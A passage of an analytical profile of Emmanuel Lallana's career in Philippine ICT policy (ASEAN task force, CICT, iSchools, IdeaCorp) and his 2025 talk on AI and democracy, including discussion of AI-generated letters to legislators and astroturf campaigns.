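# Emmanuel Lallana: his career in Philippine technology policy and his views on AI and democracy

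## How did a political scientist become a technology policy official?

Emmanuel C. Lallana is a Philippine political scientist who left university teaching in 2000 and has worked on technology policy ever since, first for a Southeast Asian regional body, then in the Philippine government, and later through IdeaCorp, a non-profit he founded. By the time he gave a talk on AI and democracy in September 2025, he had spent years helping to put computers into public schools and urging governments to go online, so he knew a good deal about how public institutions adopt new technology and where they have trouble.

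Most of Lallana's work since 2000 has been in "ICT for development", which means using information and communications technology (ICT) to improve schooling, government and incomes in poorer countries. ICT covers computers, networks, telephones and the services that run on them.

### Diliman and Hawaii

Quilinguing's *Leading the Transformation into a Digital National University*, an interview-based profile from the University of the Philippines (UP), gives the fullest account of Lallana's life. The early part of the story relies largely on Lallana's own recollections decades later.

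Lallana studied political science at UP's main campus in Diliman under Ferdinand Marcos's martial law, and was a student leader. He remembers typing and mimeographing statements on the issues of the day. Quilinguing places his activism in the "waning days" of the dictatorship, which fell in 1986, but also says he was at UP at the height of martial law. The earlier period fits better, since he was already teaching political science there in 1979.

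Lallana earned an MA in 1982 and a PhD in 1986 from the University of Hawaii at Manoa. In Hawaii he started using a laptop for his studies, when portable computers had only just come on the market. He traces his interest in technology to that laptop and to what he thought such machines might do for research, education, public service and governance.

The story is believable, but the earliest dated sign of his interest is a 1999 book on electronic policy issues in the Philippines, thirteen years after his doctorate. Southbound's *Contributing authors* lists Lallana as the book's lead author. A laptop can explain why a graduate student took to computers, but not how a political scientist ended up writing about the rules for electronic business. The subject of his thesis might help, but neither Quilinguing nor Southbound gives it or lists anything he published before 1999.

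At UP he was acting chair of his department and directed the UP Center for Integrative and Development Studies (UP CIDS), the university's policy research centre. Quilinguing gives no dates for either post. Newton Tech4Dev Network's short biography, *Emmanuel C. Lallana*, says he also taught at the University of Malaya and at De La Salle University in Manila, again without dates. He retired from teaching at UP in 2000.

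### The Foreign Service Institute

His first known government post was in foreign affairs, not technology. President Fidel Ramos, in office from 1992 to 1998, appointed him to the Foreign Service Institute, the research and training arm of the Department of Foreign Affairs. Quilinguing gives his title there as "Deputy Director", and the Newton Tech4Dev Network gives it as "Deputy Director General". These are probably two versions of the same title, but no source confirms this or gives the dates he served.

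The post involved him in diplomacy. He worked with the Philippine delegation in talks with Indonesia on the boundary between the two countries, and took part in discussions with China about the disputed islands in the South China Sea. *The Philippines' Memorial, Volume VI*, the Philippine government's volume of evidence from its later arbitration case, lists records of several meetings with China in 1995: bilateral consultations on 20–22 March, an experts' meeting on confidence-building measures on 23 March, and more talks in August. These meetings took place during Ramos's term, but the list doesn't show that Lallana attended any of them.

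This experience seems to have prepared him for his next job at least as well as the laptop did. He had worked inside a ministry and seen Southeast Asian governments negotiate with each other, and his next employer was a regional body that needed ten of those governments to agree.

### The e-ASEAN Task Force

In 1999, internet use varied widely among the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's intergovernmental bloc. Singapore had about 2,946 internet users for every 10,000 people, the Philippines had about 21, and Cambodia had fewer than one, according to figures that ASEAN took from the International Telecommunication Union.

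ASEAN's response was the e-ASEAN initiative, a plan for the whole region to take up ICT in business, society and government. At the end of 1999 it set up a task force of senior people from government and the private sector to work out the terms. ASEAN's own account doesn't name them. The task force drafted the e-ASEAN Framework Agreement, which the member states concluded in November 2000. In it they undertook to:

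- make their telecommunications systems work together;
- pass electronic commerce laws, including rules for recognising each other's digital signatures;
- open their ICT sectors to investors from other member states;
- drop duties on ICT goods traded within the region, over three years from January 2003 for the six richer members and from January 2008 for Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam.

The task force also endorsed pilot projects funded by private companies. They included a project linking schools across the region, a tourism portal, and General Motors' online marketplace for car parts. UP ran a workshop on internet law for legislators, government lawyers and judges from the four poorer members. In February 2002 ASEAN launched e-Farmers, an online trading hub meant to give farmers market prices and direct access to buyers. It began in the Indonesian province of Jambi, and ASEAN expected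 it to benefit more than 200 million farmers and their dependents.

ASEAN counted 30 pilots under way in 2002. Its later *Overview* puts the number endorsed at about 40 and refers to the "former" task force. By then, most of the e-ASEAN work had passed to the region's telecommunications and IT ministers. Both figures count approvals, and ASEAN gives no numbers for users or for projects that continued after launch, so the figures don't show how much the pilots achieved.

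According to Southbound, Lallana was executive director from 2000 to 2002. He started in the year of the Framework Agreement, but no source describes his duties, and it is unknown how much of the agreement he shaped, if any. The best account of his work is an ASEAN news release, *Infocomm Is Key to Efficiency and Good Governance* (2002), about a one-day seminar in Jakarta on 10 September 2002. He told about 25 senior Indonesian officials and private-sector IT specialists that governments needed a vision and a plan before they bought systems, and the infrastructure to support them. He cited Singapore as the regional leader. In his view, online services would promote transparency and make governments "more accountable to a well-informed citizenry".

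That last phrase is a political scientist's reason for wanting computers in government, and it is Lallana's earliest recorded statement of that reason. Djoko Agung, an Indonesian official at the same seminar, said that few Indonesians had telephones, internet access was expensive, and the government was short of money. This was a problem for Lallana's goal because online services can't make a government answerable to people who aren't online.

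After the task force, Lallana became managing consultant at the Foundation for Information Technology Education and Development, a Philippine organisation. He was also editing e-primers, a series of short introductions to the information economy.

### The commission and its powers

Lallana moved from advising to an executive role in September 2004, when President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo appointed him a commissioner of the Commission on Information and Communications Technology (CICT). She had created the commission by executive order on 12 January that year.

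The founding order, the Government of the Philippines' *Creating the Commission on Information and Communications Technology* (2004), describes the CICT as a stopgap. Congress was considering a bill for a full ICT department, and until it passed, Arroyo wanted a national body "not merely advisory in nature". The order made the CICT the executive branch's main body for ICT policy, planning and regulation. It could propose national policy, coordinate every agency's ICT plans, enforce ICT laws, and write rules for areas that private companies did not serve adequately. It also managed the e-Government Fund, which paid for putting government services on computers, and had charge of postal rules.

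A chairman with cabinet rank led the CICT, with four commissioners under him. Two held their seats because they ran existing agencies, the National Computer Center and the Telecommunications Office. Lallana held one of the other two seats and headed the Human Capital Development Group. The group's work had a clear basis in the order, which required the CICT to build Filipinos' ICT skills and to work with the Department of Education on policy for using ICT in teaching. The department continued to run the schools.

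The CICT was a strong agency on paper, but it existed only by executive order, so a president could dismantle it the same way. In July 2004 Arroyo enlarged it through a Government of the Philippines order that abolished an older advisory council and gave the CICT its staff, budget and projects. In August 2005 she returned the telecommunications regulator to the transport department to "streamline bureaucracy operations", in the words of the Government of the Philippines. The Telecommunications Office was moved there too in February 2007. Both later returned to the CICT. In 2011 Arroyo's successor, Benigno Aquino III, abolished the posts of chairman and commissioner and moved what was left of the agency into the science department.

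The date Lallana left the commission is less certain than the date he joined. Quilinguing mentions only his appointment. Computerwoche's *Philippine IT chief resigns, mulls private sector* names him as one of the four commissioners when the first chairman, Virgilio Peña, resigned in the spring of 2006. A list of the commission's officers gives 31 January 2007 as the end of his term, and none of his biographies confirms or contradicts that. The date matters because the programmes his group started grew mostly after it.

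### eSkwela, iSchools and eQuality

Quilinguing credits the group under Lallana with three programmes: eSkwela for young people who had left school, iSchools for public high schools, and eQuality for state universities and colleges.

eSkwela (from *eskwela*, school) set up community centres where out-of-school youth and adults could study with computers. Many were preparing for the Accreditation and Equivalency exam, the Department of Education's test for people learning outside the formal system. The Communication Initiative's *eSkwela Project* describes a session in three parts. Learners spent an hour on interactive computer lessons, an hour with a teacher who worked on whatever they needed, and an hour on group projects. Each centre got a network of 21 computers, a year's internet connection and training for its teachers. By late 2008 the project had turned 35 of the existing printed modules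 into electronic ones.

A grant from the APEC Education Foundation, a body linked to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, paid for only four pilot sites, and the organisers expected government money for fourteen more. The Communication Initiative does not give the size of the grant. It also reports no exam results, so it is impossible to say whether the three-hour design worked.

iSchools was much bigger, and it is the programme with the clearest link to Lallana personally. Caraga State University's *Flagship Project of the CICT* calls it his "brainchild". Caraga was a partner in the project and had reason to be polite about a commissioner, but it also reports his argument: medicine and business had taken advantage of ICT, while schools were stuck with nineteenth-century methods. Another partner, Ilocos Sur Polytechnic State College (2023), dates the start to 2006, when he was still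 in office.

*Effectiveness of the Computer and Internet Literacy Project in Public High Schools* (Lorenzo, 2016) describes how the project worked. Staff from a nearby state university inspected a proposed school and briefed its principal, teachers and parents. Before the equipment arrived, the school had to prepare a secure room with proper wiring, and its representatives attended a workshop on keeping the laboratory going after the project ended. The school then received 20 computers, a server, a printer, a projector, air conditioning and a year of free internet. The machines ran Edubuntu, a free operating system for schools. Twenty teachers took a basic computer course, and smaller groups learned to manage the laboratory or build a website. Finally, the school received a deed of donation and took over ownership and maintenance of the laboratory.

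eQuality was meant to help state universities and colleges teach IT better, and Lorenzo reports that the CICT administered iSchools through it. The commission trained university staff, who then trained the high school teachers, which was a sensible arrangement for an agency with few people outside Manila. Little else is known about eQuality, and neither Quilinguing nor Lorenzo gives a separate budget, head count or evaluation for it.

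The iSchools Project (2009) put its budget at 350 million pesos a year and said in October 2009 that it had equipped 680 schools and trained 12,400 teachers, with 37 partner universities and colleges. It had counted 360 laboratories in April and was already claiming 680 schools in July, although equipment for 320 of them was not due to start shipping until 7 August. Since 360 and 320 add up to 680, the July figure probably included schools that were still waiting for their computers. If one year's budget paid for one round of 320 schools, the cost was about 1.1 million pesos a school.

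The CICT had larger ambitions early on. According to MSU-IIT's *Ischools Project*, from another partner university, it projected that by 2010 every high school in the country would be ICT-enabled and there would be one computer for every 50 students, up from one for every 300. Internet access was the biggest problem. In March 2009 Ray Anthony Roxas-Chua, by then the CICT's chairman, said that fewer than half of the schools were online. He turned to a telephone company, which gave 49 of them a year of free broadband. That October the project won a regional government technology award for digital inclusion.

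Lorenzo's study is the most detailed evaluation. He surveyed 293 of about 1,100 teachers at recipient schools in Tarlac province, interviewed principals and ICT coordinators, and watched classes. The teachers rated the laboratories 4.25 and their training 3.53 on a five-point scale. They rated their own ICT skills 3.33 on average, which is "nearly mastered" on the questionnaire's scale. Their average for using ICT in lessons was 2.77, closest to "sometimes".

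Lorenzo's conclusion that the project was effective is too generous. His scale calls any average above 2.40 "effective", so teachers who only sometimes used the equipment in class still counted as a success. He also had no baseline or comparison schools, and he did not test the students. The list of problems is more informative than the scores. Backup power units failed, and teachers used to Microsoft software struggled with Edubuntu. Some teachers had no hands-on internet training because the school had no connection on the day of the training. Teachers who attended a course were supposed to train their colleagues, but at some schools this never happened. After the warranty ran out, schools were responsible for repairs but had no budget for them, and some couldn't find ink for the printer.

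The idea for the project was Lallana's, if Caraga is right, and so was the group that first ran it. But if he left in January 2007, he was there for the first funding round at most. The 2009 expansion, the award and the scramble for internet connections happened under Roxas-Chua and a project manager, Antonette Torres. The sources don't show who chose the free software or who decided that schools should pay for their own repairs, and those two decisions account for much of what the Tarlac teachers complained about.

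## What has Lallana written and advised on, through IdeaCorp and elsewhere?

Lallana wrote about electronic commerce in his 1999 book, *Business@Philippines.com*, and was lead author of *e-primer: An Introduction to Electronic Commerce* (2000). He then wrote about government in *e-Government in the Philippines* (2002), which compared the country's online government with the best practice abroad. Southbound gives little more than the titles of these works.

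IdeaCorp's *Public Access to Information & ICTs* (2008) includes a finding from his next survey, co-written with Samanodi. In 2003 and 2004, about half of the Philippine agencies that offered electronic services also used text messages. This was practical because far more Filipinos could send a text than get online.

His main publication from these years is the e-primer series he edited, seven books for officials and other non-specialists in the Asia-Pacific. They cover network infrastructure, electronic commerce, law, e-government, education and biotechnology. Lallana wrote the first volume. The publishers were the e-ASEAN Task Force and UNDP-APDIP, a UN programme for information technology in the region.

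### The Information Age

In the 46-page *The information age*, Lallana and Uy (2003) answer questions ranging from "What is ICT?" to what governments should do about people who lack it. The UN's library record credits Margaret Uy with "assistance", so the argument is presumably Lallana's. Much of the text summarizes other people's books, especially those by the sociologist Manuel Castells and the economist Robert Reich. Lallana's own views show mainly in what he selects, and he is open about this in the introduction, where he writes, "We imagine a future we want to live in."

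Lallana's account of the ICT revolution starts with the telephone. An analogue line carries a voltage that follows the sound, and noise builds up over distance. A digital line carries ones and zeros, which repeater stations can restore along the way, so long-distance calls became clearer and much cheaper. A three-minute transatlantic call cost $0.84 when he was writing, against nearly $800 fifty years earlier, adjusted for inflation. Once television and web pages are also sent as ones and zeros, the same network can carry them along with calls.

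Lallana also makes a political point about the internet, which he takes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. The network only moves data, while the programs run on the computers at its edges, so anyone with a connected computer can launch a new service without the network owner's permission. Lallana quotes Christopher Coward of the University of Washington, who calls this "democratizing" because it shifts power from governments and companies to individuals.

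Lallana argues that none of this happens automatically. People who profit from existing arrangements resist change, as the music industry resisted the file-sharing service Napster, and a lack of laws can also hold a technology back. "Technology is shaped by society as much as it shapes society," he writes. He told an interviewer at UP almost the same thing some twenty years later.

The primer's chapter on work is less convincing. Lallana reports the economist Jeremy Rifkin's warning that firms will use ICT to dismiss workers en masse and make the rest work longer hours. Lallana replies that the industrial revolution eliminated particular kinds of worker, not workers in general. He expects demand to grow for IT professionals, for "symbolic analysts" such as lawyers, engineers and journalists, and for people who care for others. But he includes carers because he thinks machines will soon do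 just about everything except give personal attention. If that's true, the symbolic analysts' jobs are at risk too, a conflict he doesn't address. He also suggests, wishfully, that sex and race may soon stop mattering in employment because talent is what counts.

Lallana mostly follows the sociologist Anthony Giddens on globalisation. Global markets take some powers away from the nation-state, such as control over the value of its currency. They also encourage local identities and create regions that cross borders, like the one around Barcelona. Lallana concludes that globalisation is a set of partly contradictory forces, and that its critics are wrong to see it as a single force.

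He is more hopeful about citizens and the state. He expects people to become better citizens because they will have reliable, current information about government policy online, and he expects e-government to make the state more efficient and transparent. The primer discusses propaganda as a weapon in conflicts between states, but not its possible effects on the well-informed citizen.

Lallana was still gathering material for the primer in late August 2002, about two weeks before he spoke at the e-government seminar in Jakarta, and he made similar points there. ASEAN reports him saying that online communication would widen public access to government services, including through wireless devices. He also said that simpler administrative procedures, shared databases and electronic payments would make government more efficient, and that the technology would connect local and national government.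 ASEAN's news release also mentions feedback from citizens contributing to a democratic process of government, but attributes this to the seminar's experts as a group. Lallana himself spoke of accountability, which a government can provide without giving citizens any say in its decisions.

### The digital divide, step by step

The primer's argument about the digital divide is its most developed, and it asks the most of governments. It goes like this:

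1. The divide separates people who have access to ICT and can use it effectively from people who don't. Countries on the wrong side can't compete in the global market and risk being bypassed.
2. The gap is very large. About 10% of the world's population is online. The United States, Canada and Europe have about 63% of internet users, the Asia-Pacific about 30%, and Africa and the Middle East together less than 2%.
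3. Connecting people won't close it. Over 68% of web content is in English, many people lack the literacy or the computer skills to use it, and a farmer in a poor country will rarely find anything relevant.
4. The market won't fix the content problem by itself. Commercial providers make what pays, and community projects run out of money.
5. Governments hold more of the information citizens need than anyone else, and information is a public good. They should therefore publish useful content as well as help build networks.

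Lallana also wants governments to regulate for competition so that prices stay low, to consider cutting import duties and sales taxes on IT goods, and to use ICT themselves, which would give local technology firms business. He advises developing countries to take wireless access seriously because he thinks more of their people will reach the internet by mobile phone than by computer.

Lallana's primer says that 57% of adults in the Asia-Pacific had a mobile phone, but the table it cites covers only "selected countries" in the region. That figure is hard to believe for the whole region, which includes rural China and India.

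The basic argument has held up well. Very few Filipinos were online in 1999. According to the Internet Society, some 67 million were by July 2018, which is well over half the country. Step 3 was that other barriers would remain after people got connected, and they have. GovInsider's *The Philippines made digital inclusion land by making communities co-own it* describes a regional team of the Philippine ICT department that in 2025 was still designing its programmes around literacy and other local obstacles. That is only one team, but it was working on the problem Lallana had described more than twenty years before.

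The language part of step 3 is more doubtful, and the evidence against it comes from Lallana's own organisation. IdeaCorp reported in 2008 that little online information existed in local languages and that there seemed to be no clamour for more. But it surveyed people who already used libraries, computer centres and internet cafés, most of whom had reached college. The sample didn't include people who stayed away because they couldn't read English, so the finding is weak evidence against him.

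### IdeaCorp

Lallana has been based at IdeaCorp since he left the CICT. The author's note in his *ICT for Development Policy, Process and Governance* (2011) describes IdeaCorp as an independent non-profit with him as chief executive. The note also says he was at the commission from 2004 to 2007, which supports the January 2007 departure date in the list of officers.

Lallana's biographies don't give the date he founded IdeaCorp. A survey report from April 2011 has the name "Ideacorp Inc" on it, which suggests a registered corporation, but no registration record has turned up. The earliest dated trace is a draft from February 2008, when IdeaCorp had an office in Marikina, in Metro Manila. The latest is a survey report that the University of Washington's library dates to 2012, though its recommended citation gives 2010. An undated biography from the Newton Tech4Dev Network also lists him as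 chief executive. It is unclear whether IdeaCorp is still active.

IdeaCorp's best-documented work is research on public access to computers. The 2008 study was the Philippine part of a 24-country project at the University of Washington. Coward, who directed an internet research centre there, had also commented on a draft of *The Information Age*. The library record for IdeaCorp's *Phase II Report* lists the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation as sponsor. Maria Juanita Macapagal, a sociologist, managed the project, and the rest of the team were Mina Peralta, the programme associate, a statistician and two field researchers. Macapagal and Peralta later wrote a book chapter on the same subject, *Public Access ICT in Philippines*.

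The team visited 38 places and surveyed 290 users: 132 in internet cafés, 45 in public libraries, 31 in government-funded Community e-Centers, and 82 elsewhere. By then, local governments ran more than 700 e-Centers. These charged less than private cafés, but people preferred the cafés. Few centres were well managed. The successful ones tended to have a manager with an ICT background and a local leader who listened to that manager. IdeaCorp recommended a business plan for each centre and further research on whether they could last.

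The study examined the information needs of "underserved" communities, but its sample suited that subject badly because every place the team surveyed was urban. The researchers chose sites partly for ease of transport, and they ran the survey in the summer holidays, when many regular users were away. IdeaCorp acknowledged these limits and said the results were valid only for the people it had interviewed. Its independence was also open to question, because Lallana was a former commissioner of the CICT, whose computer centre helped to train managers for the e-Center programme that IdeaCorp was assessing. The report lists Lallana first among its most useful contacts, and the CICT's former chairman, Virgilio Peña, third. Its criticism of the centres suggests that these ties didn't make the team too lenient.

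IdeaCorp later surveyed users and venues for the Global Impact Study, another University of Washington project. IdeaCorp's *Global Impact Study Philippines User and Venue Survey Final Report* (2012) received funding from the Gates Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre. In February and March 2011, IdeaCorp also surveyed people who did not use such venues, which partly filled the gap in the 2008 sample.

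### Bhutan, the World Bank and the ASEAN masterplan

Lallana's work as an adviser to governments is less well documented. His Newton Tech4Dev Network biography lists work with the government of Bhutan, the UN and the World Bank, but gives no dates or project names. It is the only evidence of his work with Bhutan and the World Bank.

It also says President Benigno Aquino III sent him a letter of commendation for his work on the ASEAN ICT Masterplan. ASEAN launched the plan in 2011, to be completed by the end of 2015. Aquino was president at the time, so the letter is plausible. But no project document naming Lallana has turned up, and a commendation doesn't show whether he drafted the plan, commented on it or helped carry it out.

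### What he taught officials about making policy

Lallana wrote one of the ten training modules of the Asian and Pacific Training Centre for ICT for Development (APCICT), a UN institute in Incheon, South Korea. The modules form a course for government officials, and by 2011 the course as a whole had reached more than 7,500 people through over 80 workshops. Lallana's module also exists in Indonesian, as *Kebijakan, Proses, dan Tata Kelola TIK untuk Pembangunan*.

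Lallana believes governments need to manage ICT because it is expensive and the risk of failure is high. He defines policy as what governments do as well as what they announce. By that definition, if every ministry buys proprietary software and there is no rule on open-source software, the government has a policy in favour of proprietary software, whether or not it meant to.

He also tells officials that good policy is the best solution all interested parties can accept, and warns them not to expect it to be the best technical answer. The parties disagree about what is best, and earlier policies have created groups who want to keep what they have.

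Lallana's definition leaves out the role of power, which mattered in the case he uses to illustrate it. The Philippine Long Distance Telephone Company, a private monopoly, campaigned against opening its market to competitors. It settled only when it became clear that President Ramos was committed to ending the monopoly. What the company found acceptable depended on how much power it thought it had left.

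Lallana favours a role for markets, but with caution. He reports that the Philippines installed more telephone lines in its first six years of competition than in thirty years of monopoly. The comparison is striking, although it doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of cheaper equipment. His evidence from Singapore is weaker because the figures of nearly S$3 billion in investment and 2,500 jobs are forecasts from a government press release of April 2000. By 2011 he could have reported the actual results. He also gives the case against relying on markets alone, which is that without an independent regulator, deregulation can shift power from the state to a few large companies.

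The best example in the module is Bhoomi, a project to computerise land records in the Indian state of Karnataka. The researchers Amit Prakash and Rahul De' compared its effects in two districts. In Mandya, the project helped farmers get credit from formal lenders, as the designers had hoped, but in Koppal it tended to reinforce exploitative relations between landowners and the people who worked the land. Prakash and De' trace the difference to how each district had administered land in the past. Lallana advises studying the setting before choosing the technology, since some unintended effects are unavoidable but planning can reduce them.

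Lallana's briefing note of the same title (2010) condenses an earlier version of the module and lists nine reasons why e-government projects fail. Only two, poor infrastructure and incompatible systems, are about technology. The others include weak project management, a lack of necessary skills, self-interested politics, and designs that ignore local needs because nobody asked local people. He advises governments to make a series of modest national plans, each building on the last. He also advises them to settle who makes decisions about ICT and who is accountable for the results, which he says very few governments have done.

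Some of this sounds like the trouble at iSchools, but none of the 2011 module's eleven case studies covers iSchools or any other CICT programme. Lallana knew those programmes first-hand, and officials might have learned more from them than from another account of Singapore.

### Digital transformation at UP

Lallana later returned to his old university, UP, to advise its president, Angelo Jimenez, on digital transformation. The two had been discussing a "digital national university" since Jimenez was on UP's Board of Regents. Quilinguing interviewed Lallana about the job early in Jimenez's presidency.

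In the interview, Lallana distinguishes digitalisation from digital transformation, terms that people often use interchangeably. Digitalisation means replacing analogue tools and procedures with digital ones. Digital transformation also requires a change in how an organisation thinks about its work and the people it serves. In his example, a university can commission the best payroll application there is, but it won't work if the staff have "the wrong attitude" and refuse to use it.

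This reflects his view that ICT applications are socio-technical systems, meaning that the people and institutions around a technology are part of how it works. He says a technology succeeds only when people "own" it, or treat it as essential to daily life. His example of success is text messaging, which he says began as a way to test phone signals and became, in Filipinos' hands, a tool for social movements and for falling in love.

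The payroll example illustrates the idea weakly because it attributes the failure to staff attitudes, when staff might have good reasons to refuse, such as software that miscalculates their pay. Bhoomi is a better example, and it also shows that whether a system is used is a poor test of its success. In Koppal, the system was used, but it helped entrench the relations that land reform was supposed to end.

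Lallana wants UP's courses to be more convenient for students and teachers, with fewer face-to-face sessions and more material online. He remembers spending several hours every semester explaining Plato, and thinks an engaging video could have done this instead. He would also like students across the UP system to take online courses at their own pace, as those at the UP Open University already do. He admits that six years, the length of Jimenez's term, is short for a "herculean" task, but says UP is already behind universities abroad.

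Replacing a lecture on Plato with a video is only digitalisation by Lallana's own definition. It would become transformation if the teacher then used the freed hours differently, perhaps for discussion, but Lallana doesn't discuss that in the interview. He also promises that teachers will still design their courses and can keep meeting students in person if they want. That fits his view that people have to adopt a technology willingly, but it also means the plan depends on persuading the faculty. Quilinguing's profile came too early in Jimenez's term to show how many teachers agreed or what UP later built.

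## What does Lallana argue about AI and democracy?

Lallana's known views on AI come from a single talk. He gave it in Quezon City on 1 September 2025, at the opening of the annual Development Policy Research Month run by the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), a government research institute. The theme was "Reimagining Governance in the Age of AI". According to PIDS (2025), the central message was that strong policies had to come before new technology.

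The record of Lallana's talk, *AI and the Future of Democratic Governance*, consists of its 15 slides and a few lines in one news report. No other writing or talk on AI by him has turned up. The title slide lists him as founder and chief executive of IdeaCorp, so he was still using that title in 2025.

The Philippine News Agency's report survives in a repost, Bayan Pilipinas' *PIDS* (2025). It quotes Lallana as saying that deepening democracy "should be the ultimate goal" of using AI. It also says he proposed fixing a "digital infrastructure deficit". His slides are about online spaces for civic life, although the phrase sounds like a shortage of cables and data centres. Malaya's *PIDS* (2025) carries much of the same report without the part on Lallana, and neither PIDS nor the Daily Tribune (2025) mentions him.

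### Where the wording comes from

Other people wrote much of the text on Lallana's slides. He links to a chapter on AI and democracy in a Cambridge handbook, an article by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner, and a paper on participatory AI by Abeba Birhane and six colleagues.

Lallana doesn't link every borrowed passage to its source. His two slides on digital public infrastructure follow the handbook chapter almost word for word, but the link to it is on an earlier slide about autocracy. His sentence about "historically marginalized communities" comes from the abstract of the Birhane paper, which he doesn't link until two slides later. He gives no source for his definition of AI literacy, and its origin is unclear. These are slides for a talk, and he may have credited people aloud.

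Lallana's own contribution seems to be the opening claim and the choice and order of sources. Most of the reasoning comes from the three works, which also contain some qualifications he left out.

### Efficient government can serve autocrats

At an event about putting policy first, Lallana began with what governments can do with AI, such as analysing data, automating routine work, detecting fraud and policing. He then listed what may come next, including personalised public services and "stronger regulatory frameworks". He argued that even if governments achieved all of this, including the better regulation, it would not mean that democracy had survived or deepened.

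His reason is that autocracies benefit from efficient officials too. The handbook chapter takes this point from the political scientist David Stasavage. Stasavage argues that early rulers often didn't know what their subjects owned or what the land produced, so they needed their subjects' cooperation to collect taxes. Subjects who could withhold information or move away could demand a say in return. Writing, maps and better measurement let officials find out for themselves, so rulers had less need for their subjects' consent. AI could extend this by showing a government far more of what its citizens own, say and do.

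This is a good argument against treating efficiency as a sign of democratic health, and it is more cautious than Lallana's position in 2002, when he expected online services to make governments more accountable. But he leaves out an important qualification from Stasavage, who thinks new technology is less likely to undermine a democracy that is already well established than one where autocracy is a real possibility. How much the argument should worry Filipinos therefore depends on how secure their democracy is, which Lallana doesn't discuss on the slides.

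### Letters from nobody

Lallana then lists three ways AI threatens democracy, all taken from Kreps and Kriner's *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023). AI interferes with representation, undermines accountability and erodes trust, in each case because it makes plausible falsehoods easy to produce. Officials can't tell what their constituents want if machines are writing the letters. Voters can't judge officials if they have a false picture of what those officials did. And people who can't tell real news from fake may stop believing accurate news as well.

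The evidence is strongest for representation, because Kreps and Kriner tested it in an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, on these letters and had it write more. Then they sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 US state legislators and compared the response rates.

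The response rate for GPT-3's letters was only 2% lower overall. The difference was not significant on guns, health care and education, and was 4% on the other three issues.

A reply is weak evidence of influence, since an office may answer anything that looks like mail from a constituent. But the experiment shows that offices mostly failed to screen out machine-written letters, even though GPT-3 made mistakes like having a "Rebecca Johnson" introduce herself as a single father. Today's models are several generations newer and write much better.

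Fake public comments were easier to catch before language models, which can word each one differently. When the US communications regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received 21.7 million, and Brookings reports that only 6% of them were unique.

A recent case in California suggests that the problem has moved beyond experiments. The Los Angeles area's air quality regulator was considering clean air rules affecting gas appliances, and CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered advocacy platform, ran a campaign against them. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign contacted over half a million people and produced more than 20,000 messages, according to Government Technology. The regulator's board rejected the rules 7 to 5, against its staff's advice. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written, according to Legal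 Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026).

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate this kind of campaigning, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club sent the letter and is a party to the dispute. Nobody has shown how many of the messages were fake, or that they changed the vote. The opponents, who included a gas utility, had also called the rules a "ban" on gas appliances in their campaign.

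The regulator discovered the problem by asking people whether they had written to it. Lallana doesn't propose this kind of verification, though it may be the most direct defence of the representation he wants to protect. In the United States, a 2026 House bill would give every federal agency a year to set a policy on how it posts and considers computer-generated comments.

### Parks and libraries for the internet

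Lallana's first remedy is digital public infrastructure. The term usually means shared public systems such as digital identity and payments, but he uses it to mean online spaces designed around civic values, a bit like parks and libraries for the internet. The handbook chapter credits this sense to the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman.

The argument for civic platforms is that private platforms make money from clicks and from posts that spread, so their owners have little reason to care whether users end up better informed. A civic platform would aim to inform people, connect them with people they disagree with as well as people they agree with, and encourage them to talk.

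Lallana doesn't say who would build, fund or run such platforms, but his source offers two options. One is many local, community-run services, with Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy platform as models of shared governance. The other is a set of publicly funded non-profit corporations. Lallana himself pointed out in 2003 that community projects run out of money, which is a problem for the first option. The non-profits would need protection from the government that funds them, given his warning about what governments can do with technology.

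Ordinary digital public infrastructure might help more with fake letters, because a digital identity system can confirm that a comment comes from a real person. But it could also give the state a list of who objected to what. Lallana doesn't address this tradeoff, though his argument about autocracy is a reason to be wary of it.

There is some evidence that civic platforms can work. The IMF's *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (2023) describes pol.is, a tool used in Taiwan. People write opinions and vote on each other's, and the software maps the results to show areas of consensus and minority views. A later version lets people chat with a language model that represents each cluster of opinion.

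Large consultations can produce so much raw material that politicians tend to ignore it. France's Great National Debate of 2019, for example, had 1.5 million participants. AI could help by sorting the material, which supports Lallana's view that the technology could deepen democracy, though politicians can also ignore a good summary.

Making participation easier also has drawbacks. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) looks at procedures that let citizens start a vote on a law. AI makes these cheaper and more frequent because it can draft the law, organise supporters and tailor the persuasion to each voter. The article warns that the same efficiency erodes deliberation and weakens civil society. Lallana's slides focus more on the quality of public discussion than on the number of votes, so this is less an objection to his proposal than a warning against judging a civic platform's success by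 how many people use it.

### What citizens would need to know

Lallana's second remedy is AI literacy, the skills to understand, use and critically evaluate AI. He focuses on critical evaluation, and wants citizens to weigh AI's drawbacks and benefits, spot bias in its outputs and understand its limits, so that they can help decide how society uses it.

Kreps and Kriner also recommend digital literacy for both the public and officials, but mainly as a way to spot fake or machine-written content. They suggest that readers watch for formulaic prose and check dubious claims against other outlets, and that legislators' staff watch for letters without local detail. The advice about style was likely to become outdated even when they gave it, and a current model can easily add a town's name to a letter. Literacy in Lallana's broader sense should stay useful longer, because a citizen can judge whether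 a welfare agency ought to use AI without being able to detect AI writing.

It also leaves a lot to individuals. Someone reading a single convincing email has no way to know that a company generated thousands like it. Institutions can do some of the checking for them. *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide*, on Schneier on Security, describes how CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation in California, collects politicians' speeches, votes and campaign contributions and uses AI to search them for anomalies. Here AI improves accountability, the second of the things Kreps and Kriner say it threatens. Lallana's slides have no example of AI actually helping a democracy, and he could have used one like this.

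### Who gets a say in the AI itself?

The third remedy, participatory AI, means that the people affected by an AI system take part in its development, deployment and governance. Lallana lists reciprocity, reflexivity and empowerment as the three attributes of good participation. He doesn't define them on the slides, but *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) explains them through three cases.

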